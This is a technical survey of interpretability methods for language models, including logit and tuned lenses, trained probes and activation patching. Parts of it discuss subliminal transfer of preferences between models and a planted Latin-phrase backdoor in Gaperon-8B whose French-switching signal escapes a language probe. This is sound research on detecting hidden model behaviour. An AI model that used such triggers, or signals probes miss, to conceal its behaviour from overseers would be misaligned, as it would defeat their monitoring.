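Now let $A$ be the same kind of table for the true log-probabilities of a language. Softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row, and adding such constants changes the rank by at most one. So if $d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1$, the model must give a wrong distribution for at least one prompt, however powerful the rest of the network is. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Whether it affects real language depends on the rank of $A$. Yang and colleagues argued that this rank is high but could not prove it.

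Despite the bottleneck, the model in the example can produce any distribution over its three tokens that gives each a nonzero probability, even though three vectors in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles. For example, the change (−1.67, 1.67) raises the logit of "087" by 2 relative to those of both "owl" and "cat". With a fourth token, the model could no longer produce every such distribution.

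A strong link between two tokens needs output vectors that training has made similar, and training does this mostly for related words. In a small Pythia model, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found other number words among the closest neighbours of "seven", and other spellings of "owl" and the word "eagle" among those of "owl". A shortage of dimensions does not force any two particular tokens to overlap strongly. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Llama's vocabulary has 1,110 number tokens of one to three digits, by Velmurugan's count. If all their output vectors pointed in random directions, the one closest to "owl" would have a cosine of about 0.05 with it. With vectors of equal length, raising that number's logit by 4, about as much as copying raised a random word's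 logit in Llama-3.1-8B, would add only 0.2 to the logit of "owl".

### Token entanglement

Zur and colleagues proposed that overlapping output vectors link numbers to animals. They call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. To find such pairs, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in its system prompt that it loves owls, then asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" ranked first, and they looked further down the ranking for the most probable numbers, such as "087".

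Next they reversed the direction. With a system prompt about loving the number 087, "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of the five most likely answers. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals.

They wanted to explain subliminal learning, the transfer of a preference from one model to another through number sequences. On their account, a model that likes owls gives "owl" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "087", so that number appears more often in the sequences. The second model learns to write "087" more often, which raises its probability of "owl". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the hypothesis as saying that promoting one token unavoidably promotes unrelated ones. "Unavoidably" is too strong, since a model can raise the probability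 of "087" without changing that of "owl" if the change avoids the part their vectors share.

The experiments show that numbers and animals can raise each other's probabilities, but Zur and colleagues did not edit any output vector to test whether the vectors cause this effect. Velmurugan separates four possible meanings of a link between two tokens. Their scores may rise and fall together, their output vectors may point in similar directions, a readout may recover the answer from an internal state, or that state may control the answer. The prompting results establish only that the scores rise and fall together. When Velmurugan measured the cosine similarity of the output vectors in Llama-3.1 models, it was only weakly correlated with the animal scores.

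The method of choosing numbers also allows other explanations. The logit of "087" after the owl prompt is the dot product of its output vector with the whole final state, not just with the part that favours owls. A number that ranks high after any prompt could therefore be chosen for many animals. Comparing each number's logit with its logit after a neutral prompt would remove that problem, but it would not exclude association, because a number that often appears near an animal's name in the training text could also pass this test.

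The size of the effect for "cat" is another reason for doubt. For the probability of "cat" to go from 1% to 90%, its logit must rise by about 6.8 relative to the other answers. Suppose the other answers' logits stayed the same and the change ran along the number's output vector. The number's own logit would then have to rise by about 11 if the cosine between its output vector and that of "cat" were 0.6, or by 136 if the cosine were 0.05. Qwen models also split numbers into digits, so "23" has no output vector of its own, and any overlap would have to involve the separate digits.

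### The same vectors with different results

Chauhan and Shah compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which have nearly the same output vectors (the correlation across all entries of the two unembedding matrices is $r = 0.979$). In the instruction-tuned model, a prompt with "you love" and a number made 18 of 20 animals more probable than an empty prompt did. In the base model, it did so for only 1 of 20. If similar output vectors were enough to link numbers to animals, the two models should have shown the effect about equally.

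The hypothesis concerns particular pairs of tokens, so a correlation over the whole vocabulary doesn't test it directly. Even with a correlation of 0.979, a typical output vector could differ between the models by about 20% of its length. Random differences of that size would barely change the angle between an animal's vector and a number's, but systematic differences could change it noticeably. Animals and numbers also make up less than 1% of the vocabulary, so their vectors could change considerably with little effect on the overall correlation. Calculating the dot products for the tested pairs in both models would show whether those pairs are equally similar in each.

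Chauhan and Shah offer two explanations for the difference in behaviour. Instruction tuning may have taught the model to activate circuits for preferences when a prompt mentions one, or base models may not treat "you love" as an instruction. They propose a control prompt, "the number is n", to decide between these explanations, but have not tried it. They expect it not to raise the probability of animal names if the effect needs a preference, and to show a similar difference between the two models if the effect reflects a general ability to follow instructions.

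A rise after the neutral prompt would count against the first explanation. No rise would be harder to interpret, because "the number is n" contains no instruction about what to like. It would also help to test a prompt that suits a base model, such as a short story in which a character who loves the number 87 names a favourite animal. If the probability of animal names then rose in the base model too, the original difference probably came from the format of the prompt.

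Chauhan and Shah report only the best number for each animal, and in the base model even that number did not raise the animal's probability for 19 of the 20 animals. This doesn't rule out spillover, because the prompt may have made every animal less likely, for example by steering the model towards a different kind of text. Suppose the prompt lowered every animal's logit by 2, while the overlap with one number added 0.5 to the logit for "owl". If the other logits stayed the same and "owl" was rare to begin with, its probability would still fall to about 22% of its starting value. Comparing different numbers within the base model would remove the prompt's general effect.

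The comparison therefore shows that similar output vectors are not enough for a number to make an animal more likely. Nief and colleagues found a comparable case in subliminal learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with small matrices added to its attention and feed-forward layers, which left the output vectors unchanged. At one setting, the trained model's answers included "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one.

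Chauhan and Shah call the geometry "necessary but not sufficient", but their data cannot show that it is necessary, because both models have these similar vectors. They acknowledge in their limitations that this part of their work includes no causal intervention. Testing necessity requires a model that lacks the overlap but is otherwise the same.

### Removing the overlap

An experimenter can create such a model by editing the target's output vector. If $\hat u_c$ is the cue's output vector scaled to length 1, the edited vector for target $t$ is

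$$u_t' = u_t - (u_t^{\top}\hat u_c)\,\hat u_c$$

In the two-dimensional example, the edit changes the output vector of "owl" from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to that of "087". The shift (1.2, 1.6) still adds 2 to the logit of "087" but now adds nothing to that of "owl". If the rise of "owl" disappears after the edit, the overlap between the two vectors was necessary for it in that model and prompt. If most of the rise remains, the network must have raised "owl" through another mechanism.

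The edit also changes the target's logit when the cue is absent. The quantity to compare is therefore the rise caused by the cue, with and without the edit, rather than the probability after the cue alone. As long as "owl" is not in the prompt, the edit does not affect any internal state, even in models such as Llama-3.2-1B that use one matrix for both embeddings and output vectors. The experimenter can thus run the two prompts once, save $\Delta s$ and calculate the split directly:

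$$\Delta z_t = \underbrace{(u_t^{\top}\hat u_c)(\hat u_c^{\top}\Delta s)}_{\text{removed by the edit}} + \underbrace{u_t'^{\top}\Delta s}_{\text{left after the edit}}$$

A partial drop is ambiguous because it could also occur if the cue raised "owl" directly, through an association. If that direct change were (2, 0), the edit would still reduce the rise from 2 to 1.28, because it removes part of the vector for "owl" itself. A first control is a random edit, which subtracts a vector of the same length, here 0.6, in a random direction. This tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

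A stricter control would remove the overlap with a different number that is as similar to "owl" as "087" is, but has little in common with "087". If the cue raised "owl" directly, both edits would reduce the rise by the same amount, but if the rise spilled over from "087", only the edit for "087" would remove it. The experimenter would still need to find out what raised "087" at the answer position, for example by switching off the heads that copy it.

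Madl applied this kind of edit to training instead of prompting. Madl trained a teacher model to favour one token, such as "seven", then trained a student to imitate the teacher's predictions on random text, with the favoured token left out of the training objective. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability for that token still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5. Removing the overlap between the token's output vector and those of its closest neighbours cut this probability to below 0.001, while the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. The result held for five teachers and eight tokens, and for one token in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

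As a control, Madl removed the token's overlap with the same number of random directions, which had no effect. But this edit was smaller, because forty random directions in Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions contain on average only 4% of a vector's squared length, while the directions of its closest neighbours contain much more. The main edit may therefore have worked partly by shortening the vector, a problem Madl also points out.

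Two further experiments avoid this problem by leaving the favoured token's output vector alone. In one, a student learned from the original model's predictions, with extra probability added to the favoured token's neighbours. Adding 0.4 raised the favoured token's probability to 0.13, while adding the same amount to random tokens left it at or below 0.0002. In the other, Madl kept a trained student fixed and calculated logits with 27 substitute output vectors. Vectors that overlapped more with the neighbours generally showed larger rises (rank correlation 0.73), and those with no overlap showed almost none. Together with the edit, these results are strong evidence that a shift can spill over through similar output vectors and have a large effect.

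They also suggest that a shortage of dimensions does not determine the size of the effect. Larger Pythia models have more dimensions for about the same number of tokens, but the favoured token's probability generally rose with model size. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-1B have nearly the same ratio of dimensions to tokens, yet the probability was 0.79 in Qwen and 0.02 in Gemma. The weaker teacher in the Gemma experiment may explain part of that gap.

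The evidence is less direct for numbers and animals. The neighbours in these experiments were mostly related words, such as "eight" for "seven". When Madl trained on number sequences, the favoured token was a digit, and 36 of its 40 closest neighbours were other numbers. The digit's probability reached only 0.017, though the edit again removed the effect. Training also changes the network's weights, whereas a number in a prompt must produce the whole shift through attention. Making the same edit to an animal's output vector in a prompted model would directly test Zur and colleagues' proposal.

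## Reading the prediction layer by layer

Applying the output vectors to the state at every layer, with and without the cue, shows where the cue starts to raise the target's score. The logit lens uses the output vectors directly, the tuned lens first applies a correction fitted for each layer, and a trained probe replaces the output vectors with a classifier for a chosen property. These methods read states without changing them, so they can show what information a state contains but not whether the model uses it.

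### The logit lens

At layer $l$ and answer position $n$, the logit lens gives token $v$ the score

$$z_v^{(l)} = u_v^{\top} N(x_n^{l})$$

The logit lens applies the final-logit formula to an earlier state, so it has no parameters to fit. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as replacing everything that later layers would add with zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that using the lens means assuming the model already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. The cue's effect at layer $l$ is the target's score with the cue minus the target's score without the cue.

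A token can score highly in the middle layers of a model but not in the final layer. In a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues, a participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The token "steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

The lens also works badly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the current input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens across all kinds of text. Its average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A constant bias matters less in a cue experiment because it affects both runs, so subtracting one from the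 other largely cancels it.

A bigger problem is that the lens misses information. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a second prompt and has the model describe its content. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of 8,864 reasoning steps. In the other 24.4%, only Patchscopes found the expected answer.

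At the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's output, because the two formulas are identical there. In the same study, the lens's top token matched the model's in more than 99% of cases. A mismatch is usually caused by a mistake, such as applying the final normalisation twice or scoring the wrong spelling of the target. This check doesn't show that the readings at earlier layers are correct.

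The check also casts doubt on a result in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf added function vectors, which represent a task, to the states of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector for naming capital cities produced the right answer up to 88% of the time. However, the lens had the right first token among its top ten in at most 5.6% of cases without the vector and 7.8% with it. Nadaf concludes that such vectors work through directions that cannot be decoded with the output vectors.

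If the 7.8% maximum includes the last layer, the model's own final ranking puts the expected token first in at most 7.8% of cases, yet the model answers correctly in 88%. The two scores probably measure different things. The steering score accepts the capital anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens score requires one particular token to come first. A different spelling or an introductory word could therefore account for much of the gap.

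### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$z_v^{(l)} = u_v^{\top} N(A_l x_n^{l} + b_l)$$

For a model with 4,096-dimensional states, this means about 16.8 million fitted numbers per layer. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and minimises the average difference between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_l$:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_{l,v}}\right]$$

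Belrose and colleagues fitted the lens in 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model they tested, and with less bias. To check that the lens depends on the same information as the model, they found the directions in layer 18 of Pythia-410M that most affected the lens, then erased each one from the model's states. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

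The tuned lens's correction is linear, so it can still miss information that a later layer transforms nonlinearly. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of a head whose output favours the answer only after passing through a feed-forward layer. Suppose the output vector for a French word is (1, 0), and the cue adds (0, 3) to the state. The logit lens shows no change in the word's logit. If the last feed-forward layer responds to the second coordinate by adding 3 to the first, the logit rises by 3 only at that layer. A tuned lens could learn to use the second coordinate earlier, but only if this conversion is common in the text used to fit it, which it probably isn't when the cue is rare.

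The tuned lens can also make a prediction seem to appear too early, because it is trained to predict the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt. Without $b_l$, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. The tuned lens therefore needs a check on held-out text as well as the last-layer check. The cue's effect should also remain after subtracting the readings from a run without the cue, since this subtraction nearly cancels $b_l$.

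The same paper proposes the Jacobian lens, which replaces $A_l$ with the average effect that a small change at layer $l$ has on present and later final states:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The J-lens found unstated intermediate steps better than the other two lenses, but predicted the next token worse through most of the network. It also may not suit every model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that, on GPT-2, even the best version of the J-lens ranked the expected tokens about 100 times lower than the logit lens did.

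### Trained probes

A probe can look for any property that an experimenter can label, such as the language of a text or a word several tokens ahead. A linear probe gives property $c$ the probability

$$P(c \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wx + b)_c$$

and training fits $W$ and $b$ to labelled states. This freedom makes false positives easy. With 60 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Only its accuracy on new examples counts.

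Even that accuracy can mislead if a few labels are very common. A second probe trained on the same states with shuffled labels measures how far such shortcuts go. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$S = \text{accuracy with real labels} - \text{accuracy with shuffled labels}$$

Nadaf used small two-layer networks as probes and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the top ten. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models. But probes with shuffled labels scored between 0.88 and 0.99, because guessing common colours was usually enough. When the task was to name a word's first letter, the probe for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 0.912 with real labels and 0.346 with shuffled ones, so it had clearly found information about the particular word.

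Nadaf tested the probes on words that were not in the training set. If the same words appear in training and testing, the control should give each word the same random label in both, so that it also measures how well the probe can memorise words. Neither version of the test can show that the model uses what the probe detects.

### What each mechanism predicts

The candidate mechanisms differ more at earlier positions than at the answer position.

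| Mechanism | Earlier positions | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A probe can identify the cue at its own position from the start | The cue word gains in layers with heads that attend to the cue |
| Association | The target may appear in the state of the cue or the prompt's subject | The target gains when heads retrieve it or feed-forward layers respond to the cue |
| Task state | A probe can identify the task before any answer appears | Suitable answers gain in later layers and vary with the query |
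| Similar output vectors | No separate prediction | The target gains in the same layers as the token it overlaps with |

For similar output vectors, the prediction can be exact. If the cue changes the normalised state only along the output vector of token $c$, the target $t$ should gain in a fixed proportion at every layer:

$$\frac{\Delta z_t^{(l)}}{\Delta z_c^{(l)}} = \frac{u_t^{\top}u_c}{\lVert u_c\rVert^2}$$

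In the earlier example with "owl" and "087", the ratio is 0.6. A lens reading can confirm this ratio, but association could also raise the probabilities of both tokens together.

A late rise in the logit lens is consistent with every row of the table. The heads that copy the cue may be in late layers, a late feed-forward layer may turn an association into output tokens, and a task state may take many layers to produce an answer. Spillover happens whenever the overlapping token gains probability, which may also be in late layers.

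Plotting probabilities instead of logits makes the prediction seem to form later than it does. Suppose the log-odds of the target start at −12 in layer 16 and rise by 1 in every layer. The probability is only 1.8% at layer 24, then reaches 50% at layer 28 and 98% at layer 32. The curve suggests a sudden change, although every layer raised the log-odds equally. Plotting the difference between the target's logit and a competitor's logit would show the steady rise.

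Information can also be present well before it fully affects the lens's predictions. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the states of words such as "bank" in sentences about money and rivers. In GPT-2 small, the states for the two meanings differed most in the middle layers, but the lens's predictions differed most in the late layers.

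Scott and colleagues then moved the word's state from one sentence to the other. The top ten predictions matched those of the source sentence 77% to 79% of the time when the state came from a middle layer, and about 97% of the time when it came from a late layer. They had chosen sentence pairs that shared fewer than 40% of these predictions. Much of the information that determined the output was therefore available before the lens showed its largest difference.

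### A trigger that a language probe misses

The language-switching trigger in Gaperon-8B is an extreme case. Kulumba and colleagues added the planted phrase, three Latin words (nine tokens), to the end of English texts. They measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. Over 100 prompts, the median difference was +5.5 with the phrase, −0.5 with its nine tokens in random order, and −0.7 without it. Reordering whole words had much less effect. The phrase switched the language 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed.

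To find where the signal travels, the team replaced the phrase's embeddings with random noise and then restored the original state at the answer position, one layer at a time. The restored share of the effect rose gradually through layers 3 to 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. The ten most important heads in layers 3 to 6 together restored only about 20% to 25% of the effect.

None of the feed-forward layers from 5 to 30 restored any of the effect on its own. The feed-forward part of layer 31, the last layer, restored 62% to 63%. Attention in layer 17 restored another 22%, but this result varied widely between prompts, and follow-up tests did not establish what that layer does.

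Random noise was a harsh comparison because it produced broken text instead of ordinary English in 6 of the 10 outputs that the team inspected. Replacing the phrase with common English words gave nearly the same results at layers 7, 15 and 31. But restoring the state at layer 3 brought back 47% of the effect with common words, compared with 1% with random noise. The last layer's role is therefore well supported, but it is less certain where the signal starts to reach the answer position.

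The team also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 sentence pairs. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. After the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer. Yet replacing the state at the answer position at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction.

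The experiments support only the weaker claim that the state contains a signal for French output that these probes do not detect. Calling that signal orthogonal to the French direction requires a well-defined French direction, which the team tried to obtain by averaging the differences between 30 French sentences and their English equivalents. These differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. From layer 16 to layer 29, where the signal seemed most hidden, their directions varied so much that the paper describes the French direction as poorly defined. It acknowledges that there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, but its conclusion still calls the signal orthogonal.

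More sentence pairs might fix this. If the differences share one direction and otherwise vary independently, with average pairwise cosine $c$, the average of $m$ differences has a cosine with the shared direction of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/m}}$$

With $c = 0.01$, the cosine is 0.48 for 30 pairs and 0.95 for 1,000 pairs. A direction that looks unstable with 30 pairs could therefore become usable with more data.

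Even with a reliable direction, near-orthogonality would be weak evidence of a special hidden subspace, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost orthogonal. High dimensionality also limits the probes. With the usual penalty on large weights, a logistic regression can use only directions spanned by its training states. The states from 60 sentences span at most 60 dimensions, which contain on average 1.5% of a random vector's squared length.

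The labels raise another problem, because the probes were trained to recognise the language of a sentence the model had just read. In the triggered prompts, the model had read English and was about to write French, so "English" may have been the correct label. An English request for a French translation would test this. If the probes also classified that prompt as English until the last layer, the trigger's signal would look much less unusual.

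A more suitable probe would compare the phrase in its correct order with scrambled versions, then test the result on new English texts. It would probably find the signal before the last layer, because the neurons in that layer also detect their inputs with dot products. Kulumba and colleagues don't report a control with shuffled labels, which would guard against false positives, but the main concern here is that a probe could miss a real signal.

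### A rhyme that probes find but most models ignore

Probes can also find information that seems to have no effect on the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". The second line should end in a word like "night". They tested whether the state at the newline, before the model writes the second line, already contains the coming rhyme.

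They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline predicted the final rhyme word better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency, although the rhyme word in the couplets was also about eight tokens away on average.

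The newline can attend to "fright", so its state may contain that word without containing a plan to write "night". The probe could then predict "night" by learning which words rhyme. To measure how much the probe can achieve by learning word pairs, one could assign each first-line word a random partner, keep the pairs the same in training and testing, and train the probe to predict the partner. Ma and Rui mention that the newline may collect information passively, and they used activation patching to test whether the models use that information.

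They took states from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear", and inserted them at either the last word or the newline. The table gives the share of completed couplets that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the states at all layers.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
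| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which replacing the newline state had a large effect. In the other ten, it changed the rhyme in at most 7% of cases. When Ma and Rui replaced states one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30, while the newline's effect rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. The 95% interval for the peak is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

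The change depended on a few attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the output of any one head had no effect, but replacing five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test that changed only what these heads read from the last word, the rhyme changed 57% of the time. Replacing random sets of heads had no effect.

The other models may still use the newline to some extent, despite their near-zero results. Replacing the newline's state leaves the original rhyme word in place, and later positions can still attend to that word. If both positions carried the rhyme and the original word had more influence, changing the newline alone would do little. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the original word's state changed the rhyme even in late layers. Both models therefore kept reading the rhyme from that word, even though the probes found rhyme information at the newline.

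## Activation patching: finding which internal state carries the effect

Probes detected the coming rhyme in the state at the newline in many models, but only replacing that state showed that Gemma-3-27B relied on it and most of the others did not. Activation patching is a systematic way to make such replacements. An experimenter copies an internal state from a donor run into a recipient run, lets the recipient run finish, and measures how far its output moves towards the donor's.

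### The procedure

For the question about Greece, the steps are:

1. Choose a donor prompt, "Africa Greece is located on the continent of", and a recipient prompt that starts with "Asia" instead. As before, the two cues need the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its internal states, which researchers call caching.
3. Run the model on the recipient prompt and record the logits of "Africa" and "Asia".
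4. Choose one layer and one position. Run the recipient prompt again, but overwrite the state there with the donor's. The model computes everything later from this mixture.
5. Record both logits again, then repeat steps 4 and 5 for other layers and positions.

The usual score is the recovery, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define as the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. If $D$ is the logit of "Africa" minus that of "Asia", then

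$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose the recipient run gives "Africa" a logit of 9 and "Asia" 13, and the donor run gives the reverse. $D$ is then −4 in the recipient and +4 in the donor. If the patched run gives "Africa" 11.5 and "Asia" 10, $D$ is 1.5 and the recovery is 5.5/8, or 0.69.

Like any logit difference, this score can also rise because of damage. If both logits drop to 5, the recovery is 0.5, even though the logit of the donor's answer hasn't risen. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow rules stated in the prompt, counts a changed answer only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. That threshold suits prompts where the two answers have most of the probability. Here, "Asia" and "Africa" both have lower logits than "Europe", so it is better to check that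 the logit of "Europe" stays about the same.

Recovery becomes unstable when donor and recipient start with similar logit differences, because the denominator is close to zero. Velmurugan, who copied answer-position states between prompts with different numbers, avoided the division by fitting a regression across many pairs:

$$z_{\text{patched}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_{\text{donor}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{recipient}}$$

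If $\beta$ is near 1 and $\gamma$ near 0, the patched run follows the donor. An earlier version of the analysis subtracted the recipient's score from both the patched score and the donor's. Two differences that share a term can correlate without any real effect, and the method failed a test with shuffled donors.

Two controls take little extra work. Copying a state into its own run must leave the output unchanged, and adding a random vector of the same length as the real change should have little effect on the chosen answers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used both, with patches at a single number in the prompt and at the prompt's last token. It also chose its layers on 128 questions and tested them on 512 others, because choosing the best layer and measuring its effect on the same prompts would exaggerate the result, just as picking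 the best number for each animal did.

### Sufficient states and necessary states

Copying a state from a run with the cue into a baseline run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that state is sufficient to raise the later word's probability. The reverse, which they call noising, copies the baseline's state into the run with the cue to test whether the state is necessary for the rise.

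The two tests can give different results, as in the earlier example of two routes to "German", because every state outside the patch comes from the recipient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. In a baseline run on two random words, restoring the head's output doesn't bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already reflects both words. In the run on "Nobel Peace", replacing any one of the two word embeddings, the head's output or the neuron's output with its baseline value removes "Prize". Testing only for sufficiency can therefore find the last state in a sequence and miss earlier states that are necessary.

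With two matched cues, one patch provides evidence of both sufficiency and necessity. In the numerical example, the logit for "Africa" rose by 2.5 of a possible 4, which measures how far the donor's state is sufficient to raise it. The logit for "Asia" fell by 3 of a possible 4, which measures how far its advantage depended on the state that the patch removed. The recovery combines both changes.

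A patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "Asia" for "Africa" finds states that distinguish the two continents, but not states that respond the same way to any continent. To find those, you would need a donor prompt with an unrelated word, such as "Promotion", in place of the continent. Likewise, to study task state, you need two prompts that set different tasks.

### Swapping a token or adding noise

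An experimenter can also create a baseline by adding random noise to the cue's embedding, which removes the need to find a matching word. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, at the landmark's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped landmarks. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

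An experiment on the naming task suggests why. In ordinary prompts, the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When the names are swapped, these heads still favour the correct name, which is now the other one. When noise was added instead, they divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that normally steer this attention, they recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

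The noise had thus disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps for this reason, though they don't dismiss all results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Patching several layers at once also enlarges the effect. Restoring a window of feed-forward layers typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. A result for a window of five layers therefore may not hold for any one layer in it.

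### Logit difference or probability

The scale used to measure an effect can determine which components an experiment finds. In the naming task, two heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's logit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which in one experiment meant a drop in probability of at least 0.027. The right name's average probability in the baseline run was only 0.03, so a suppressing head had to push it almost to zero to count. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. When Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference instead, they detected both.

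When the baseline used three unrelated names, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.0005, and a test based on probability missed both suppressors. This problem is common in cue experiments because many target tokens are improbable without the cue. A search for copy suppression should therefore use logits.

The scale also affects how important each position seems. With swapped landmarks, the summed effects at the landmark's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. The probability result suggests that the model handles the fact mainly at the last token, while the logit difference suggests that several positions contribute.

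### Where the answer position takes control

Patching the whole state at the answer position after the last layer must reproduce the donor's output exactly, because only the final normalisation and the output vectors come after that state, and they are the same in both runs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this, as well as the same result for a patch that replaces all positions in one layer. A recovery of 100% at the last layer therefore gives no information about the mechanism.

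The other end is fixed too. Before the first layer, the two prompts about Greece differ only in the cue's embedding, so replacing it turns one prompt into the other. The recoveries at both ends follow from the architecture:

| Patched states | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue position | 1 | 0 |
| Answer position | 0 | 1 |
| All positions | 1 | 1 |

Any other value points to an error in the code. The informative result is where, between these ends, the effect shifts from the cue position to the answer position.

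Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, mapped this change for prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the answer repeats the first noun. The donor and recipient prompts differed only in that noun, for example "linguist" and "actor". In OLMo-2-13B, the patch worked at the noun in early layers and at the prompt's final token in late layers.

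The depth at which this change occurs varies between models and tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Velmurugan found that the donor's state had almost no control over the animal scores halfway through the layers ($\beta$ = 0.038) and partial control three-quarters of the way through ($\beta$ = 0.592). In the 70-billion-parameter model, it had strong control at the halfway point ($\beta$ = 0.773). In Rana's experiments on forbidden words, answer-position patches in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no effect in early layers and a clear effect in the last eight.

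If patching either position has little effect in the middle layers, other positions probably carry the information. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched Qwen2.5-0.5B using two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word's unpatched state still influenced the answer.

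Patching only some of the positions can also give a recovery above 100%. On a similar task in Pythia-410M, patching both words together gave a recovery of 120% at one layer and 122% at another. This isn't necessarily an error, because a mixture of donor and recipient states can shift the answer further than the donor prompt does.

### From positions to heads and paths

The layer where patching the answer position begins to control the prediction narrows the search for the heads that bring the information there. The next step is to patch the output of one head at a time, at the answer position only. If a head copies the cue, patching in its output from the donor run should raise the probability of the donor's cue word.

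Such a patch still affects everything after the head. Path patching restricts the change to a single receiving component. If the input to a later component $B$ is $x$ in the recipient run, and an earlier component $A$ has output $A_{\text{rec}}$ there and $A_{\text{don}}$ in the donor run, then $B$ receives

$$x' = x - A_{\text{rec}} + A_{\text{don}}$$

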